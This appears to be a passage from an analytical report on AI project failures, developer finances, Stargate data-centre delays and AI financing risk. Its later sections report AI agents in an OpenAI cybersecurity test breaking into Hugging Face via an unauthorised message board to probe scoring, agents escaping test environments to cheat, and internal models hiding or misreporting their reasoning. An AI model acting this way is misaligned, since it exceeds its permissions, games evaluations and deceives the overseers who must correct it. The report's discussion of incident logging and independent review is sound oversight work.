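Some engineers think these projects go wrong because teams estimate them like ordinary software. Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah (2026), in *Five Fatal Assumptions*, criticise "T-shirt sizing", in which a team labels a job small, medium or large by comparing it with past jobs. They argue that this relies on five assumptions that fail for AI:

- Twice as much work takes twice the effort.
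- Experience with similar jobs is a good guide.
- Extra staff shorten the schedule.
- Teams can build the parts separately.
- Everyone can tell when the job is finished.

Brooks had already rejected the third for ordinary software, and the FAA's engineers could have disputed the fourth. The others are more specific to AI. A team that has built a chatbot for personnel questions may learn little about how long one for technical support will take, because the difficulty lies in the data. A system can also meet its accuracy target and then fail a legal or safety review, leaving a lot of work to do on a project that seemed finished. The three engineers, who work at the networking company Cisco, say that raising accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent often takes ten times the effort, but they offer no project data to support this.

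The paper recommends estimating again at five checkpoints, starting with the state of the data and ending with the plan for running the system, and being willing to stop at any of them. This resembles the cheap trials that make a portfolio of risky projects affordable. Nobody has tested whether this method gives better estimates. In the paper's invented example, an initial estimate of 6 to 8 weeks becomes 12 to 16. But the delays found at the checkpoints add 11 to 14 weeks, which would make the total 17 to 22 unless some of the work overlapped.

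### Why organisations abandon AI systems

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems, using a public database of AI incidents and a survey of 28 people who work on AI systems. They found 91 abandoned systems in the database. The survey produced 17 cases, including five in which the organisation kept going although the respondent thought it should have stopped.

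| Reason (a case can have several) | Public incidents (91) | Survey (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 89% | 18% |
| Difficulties in development | About a quarter | 82% |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4% | 53% |

The two sources lead to almost opposite answers. Journalists and campaigners report systems that have harmed somebody, and 85 per cent of the public cases had already gone into use. Neither these cases nor the seventeen from volunteers can be used to establish how common each reason is.

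Several of the survey's cases resemble what happens in other software projects. One organisation tried to build its own language model to compete with the industry, but gave up at the evaluation stage when buying one looked cheaper. Two teams trained models even though they lacked reliable correct answers to check them against, and later stopped. Most respondents said their organisation had no formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. In one of the five cases that continued, a respondent had warned a client that the system might make things up when extracting details from leases, but the client wanted a solution that used AI.

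## Spending, demand and harm at the leading AI developers in 2025 and 2026

While many organisations were giving up on their own AI systems, the companies that sell the largest models found customers easily. By December 2026 more than a billion people used AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September, twelve times its $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Lack of demand therefore looks like the least likely reason for these programmes to fail, but they could still lose a great deal of money, and their products could hurt people.

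### Plenty of customers, uncertain profits

Google Wave's waiting list measured curiosity, because joining was free. Revenue is much better evidence of demand, and Anthropic says its latest growth came from higher usage. Revenue doesn't directly show how many customers stay, since new ones can replace those who leave. But Anthropic would have struggled to add $5.4 billion of revenue in a single quarter if most customers left after a few months.

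It is harder to tell whether those customers pay enough:

| Anthropic, 2026 | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's operating loss looks worse than it is, because its expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion is even less informative, since most of it was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares and had risen in value.

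Investors have better reasons to worry about computing costs and prices. Anthropic bought a lot of computing power under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. If several developers sell similar models, competition could pass most of the benefit to customers and leave the developers with poor profits despite high demand, as has happened to airlines for decades.

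### Stargate and the delayed data centres

To serve these customers, developers need data centers and the electricity to run them. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Reuters' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* (2026) describes it as a project of up to $500 billion and 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

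Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that only 0.3 gigawatts of Stargate's capacity were running by April 2026, at Abilene in Texas. Six other American sites were under construction, and Epoch AI projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. A data centre provides no computing power until part of it is nearly finished, so having 3 per cent of the capacity after fifteen months doesn't mean the plan is late. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) put the cost of another Texas site at $32.5 billion, but the site still had no computing power online in July.

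The best-known setback was at Abilene, where in March 2026 the partners dropped plans for a possible 600-megawatt addition to the 1.2 gigawatts they were already building. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributed this to long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", and Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* notes that the two companies' much larger 4.5-gigawatt agreement was still on track. Gardizy's *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion* reports that OpenAI had turned down the extra capacity several weeks before the news came out. OpenAI may have done so because it preferred to make room for newer chips elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*.

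This looks more like an ordinary change of plan than a failure. Meta considered leasing the expansion site instead. Later that month Microsoft took over a Texas project that OpenAI hadn't wanted (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus, equal in capacity to the entire original Stargate plan (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The FAA also kept changing the requirements for its air-traffic system, but no one else wanted to take over that system when it was half-finished.

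A Stargate site in New Mexico, called Project Jupiter, has more serious problems. Its developers plan to generate 2.45 gigawatts on the site from natural gas. In July, ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) relayed an estimate that gas supply problems could delay the site by a year or two. The state's land commissioner had twice blocked the pipeline's route because of water demand and extra emissions. By August the pipeline had been delayed to 2027, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Oracle отложила строительство газопровода для крупнейшего дата-центра стоимостью $165 миллиардов*, which puts the cost of the site at $165 billion. In September Oracle responded to the energy delays by sending the developer a *force majeure* notice, a claim that events outside a company's control have disrupted a contract (Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer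 of New Mexico data center*).

Stargate's developers chose to build their own power plants because they thought connecting to the electricity grid would take too long. In northern Virginia, the wait had grown from two years to as much as seven. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* argues that the sites have still been slower and more expensive to build than those of OpenAI's competitors. A freeze on permits in Texas may also push the final decision on a gas-powered data centre for Microsoft into 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision*). Companies that buy chips instead of hiring programmers avoid some of the coordination problems that Brooks described, but they have to coordinate with landlords, gas suppliers and state officials.

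These cases are a poor guide to how common delays are, because data centres that open on time get little press coverage. SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites, dismissed a widely repeated claim that half of the American data centres due in 2026 were late. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of the year had changed by only about 1 per cent, and its forecast for rented sites had changed by less than 5 per cent.

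### How a fast-growing company can lose money

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion alone. The payments are spread over many years and revenue is still growing quickly, so that comparison exaggerates the danger, but Anthropic now depends on that growth.

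Suppose a developer has revenue of $60 billion this year and expects to double it next year. It will spend $20 billion on staff and other costs. It can sign a contract for all the computing power it expects to need, at a fixed $80 billion, or buy computing power as customers use it, at 75 cents for each dollar of revenue. With these invented figures, next year's profit depends on growth as follows:

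| Growth | Revenue | Profit with the fixed contract | Profit buying as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $120 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $90 billion | −$10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 33% | $80 billion | −$20 billion | $0 |

The fixed contract is the better choice if the forecast is right. But it commits the developer to $100 billion of costs however much revenue it earns, so revenue has to grow by 67 per cent to break even. Even growth of 50 per cent would result in a loss of $10 billion. In practice, the developer might be able to sell some of the spare computing power if other companies still wanted it.

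Anthropic's loss in the third quarter had roughly the opposite cause. It had too little capacity under long contracts and had to buy more expensive capacity, so signing more long contracts is a reasonable response to its current problem. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which would cover a bad year or two.

### Why lending to many AI companies may not spread the risk

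Other companies have made similar commitments, often with borrowed money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a supplier helps to pay for its customers' purchases. It is opaque partly because many of the debts belong to separate companies set up to own the data centres, while the large technology companies guarantee these debts or promise to pay rent.

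According to Bank of England figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, and the Bank thinks these could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

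A lender might hope to reduce this risk by lending to five different businesses, such as an AI developer, a cloud company, a chip maker, a data-centre landlord and a power supplier. If each has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and the defaults are independent, the chance that three or more default is slightly under 1 per cent.

But if all five depend on AI revenue, they can fail together, like the ten bets that all depended on people wearing headsets. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI revenue disappoints. If it does, each business has a 50 per cent chance of defaulting; otherwise, none defaults. The chance of three or more defaults is then 10 per cent. The companies compete, but they have all assumed that customers will buy much more AI.

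The same assumption makes Abilene's recovery less reassuring. OpenAI could turn down the extra capacity without much harm because other companies wanted more. If demand for AI fell, AI companies would probably all try to leave their leases at once.

The Bank said that AI investment had supported global growth and that the British financial system had been resilient, and it did not predict a crash. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, with limited effects on other markets. But the Bank also suggested that so much borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world. People with mortgages could therefore bear some of the cost even if they have never invested in AI.

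### Systems that work and still cause harm

When the partners in Confirm abandoned their reservation system, they lost their money, but travellers could still book rooms. The direct loss from a cancelled project is rarely much larger than its budget. An autonomous system can do much more damage than it cost to build, because it acts on the world outside the project.

An AI agent can also cause harm without failing at its task. Horizon ruined sub-postmasters because it made mistakes that the Post Office denied, but an AI agent that attacks the wrong computers may cause harm because it is good at breaking into them.

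In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to investigate at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

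Explanations of the agents' behaviour have changed. Citing OpenAI's first account, The Decoder reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Neither explanation requires hostility towards Hugging Face. METR's conclusion is more detailed, but three people had only six days to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done, and 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were fake.

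The agents were a success by the usual standards for software projects. OpenAI wanted to know whether they had strong cybersecurity skills, and they did. An auditor would have found nothing wrong with the budget or schedule, and checking the agents against their requirements would have revealed a problem only if the requirements stated what the agents must not do.

More capable agents can also cause more harm even if they misbehave less often. Suppose a developer's agents try something forbidden in one task out of 10,000 and succeed in a tenth of those attempts. That is one harmful success in 100,000 tasks. If the next version tries half as often but succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the developer could truthfully report that it had halved the rate of misbehaviour, but harmful successes would rise fourfold, to one in 25,000 tasks.

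There have been other incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder says Anthropic reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI did give outsiders access, which was better than Cruise's silence about the woman its car had dragged, but it did so voluntarily.

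### Models that developers may be unable to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) described debates inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it, which made it harder for researchers to catch dangerous behaviour by reading what the models wrote. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

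The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people can't show what most of the staff believe. But they know more about the unreleased models than outsiders do, and the Hugging Face attack gives their worries some support.

If they are right, a developer could spend billions on a model that works extremely well and that millions of people would buy, but be unable to sell it safely. The accounts would look much like those of a cancelled project, although none of the well-known software failures was quite like this.

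Some people have suggested keeping the strongest models inside the companies. This would stop the public from misusing them, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Does heavy spending add pressure to deploy?

Some of the employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Large spending commitments could make this more likely, because developers must pay them whether or not a model is ready.

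Suppose releasing a model early would earn a company an extra $4 billion but carry a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster that bankrupts it. If the owners' stake is worth $100 billion, their expected loss is $5 billion, which exceeds the gain, so they should wait. Now suppose disappointing growth and fixed commitments reduce their stake to $40 billion. Their expected loss falls to $2 billion, so an early release looks profitable, even though the danger to everyone else hasn't changed.

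The same example shows that money can also make a company more cautious. A company with a valuable business has a strong reason to avoid a disaster, and Cruise lost its permits soon after its accident. The pressure to take risks should be greatest at companies that are close to failing. Anthropic is not close to failing, since it has large reserves and is growing rapidly, but several developers might be if demand for AI fell sharply.

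The developers' recent behaviour is mixed. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly, and to some extent it already has. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones). It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

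Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Yet ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and for government power to block dangerous systems (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators inside each company. The law would also limit how quickly developers could use AI to improve AI. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build more capable ones. He opposes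 a general pause because he thinks powerful AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states might build it first.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times saw the difference as a sign of pressure from investors to keep up with rivals. That is plausible, though a company with no debts or outside investors could make the same decision for fear of falling behind. Amodei says that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Anthropic can still sell the model during the wait, so it mainly gives up development speed.

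A law could remove some of this pressure, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a rule for everyone sets each of them back less. Amodei also hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers, though he accepts that competition can also push them toward weaker ones. His November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). People have some reason to be wary when a leading company proposes rules for its own industry, since it may find them easier to follow than smaller rivals would.

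A waiting period is useful only if someone uses it to look for problems and has the power to act on them. The gap between the two waves of Phoenix, for example, did little good. Anthropic says it will postpone training its next model again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.
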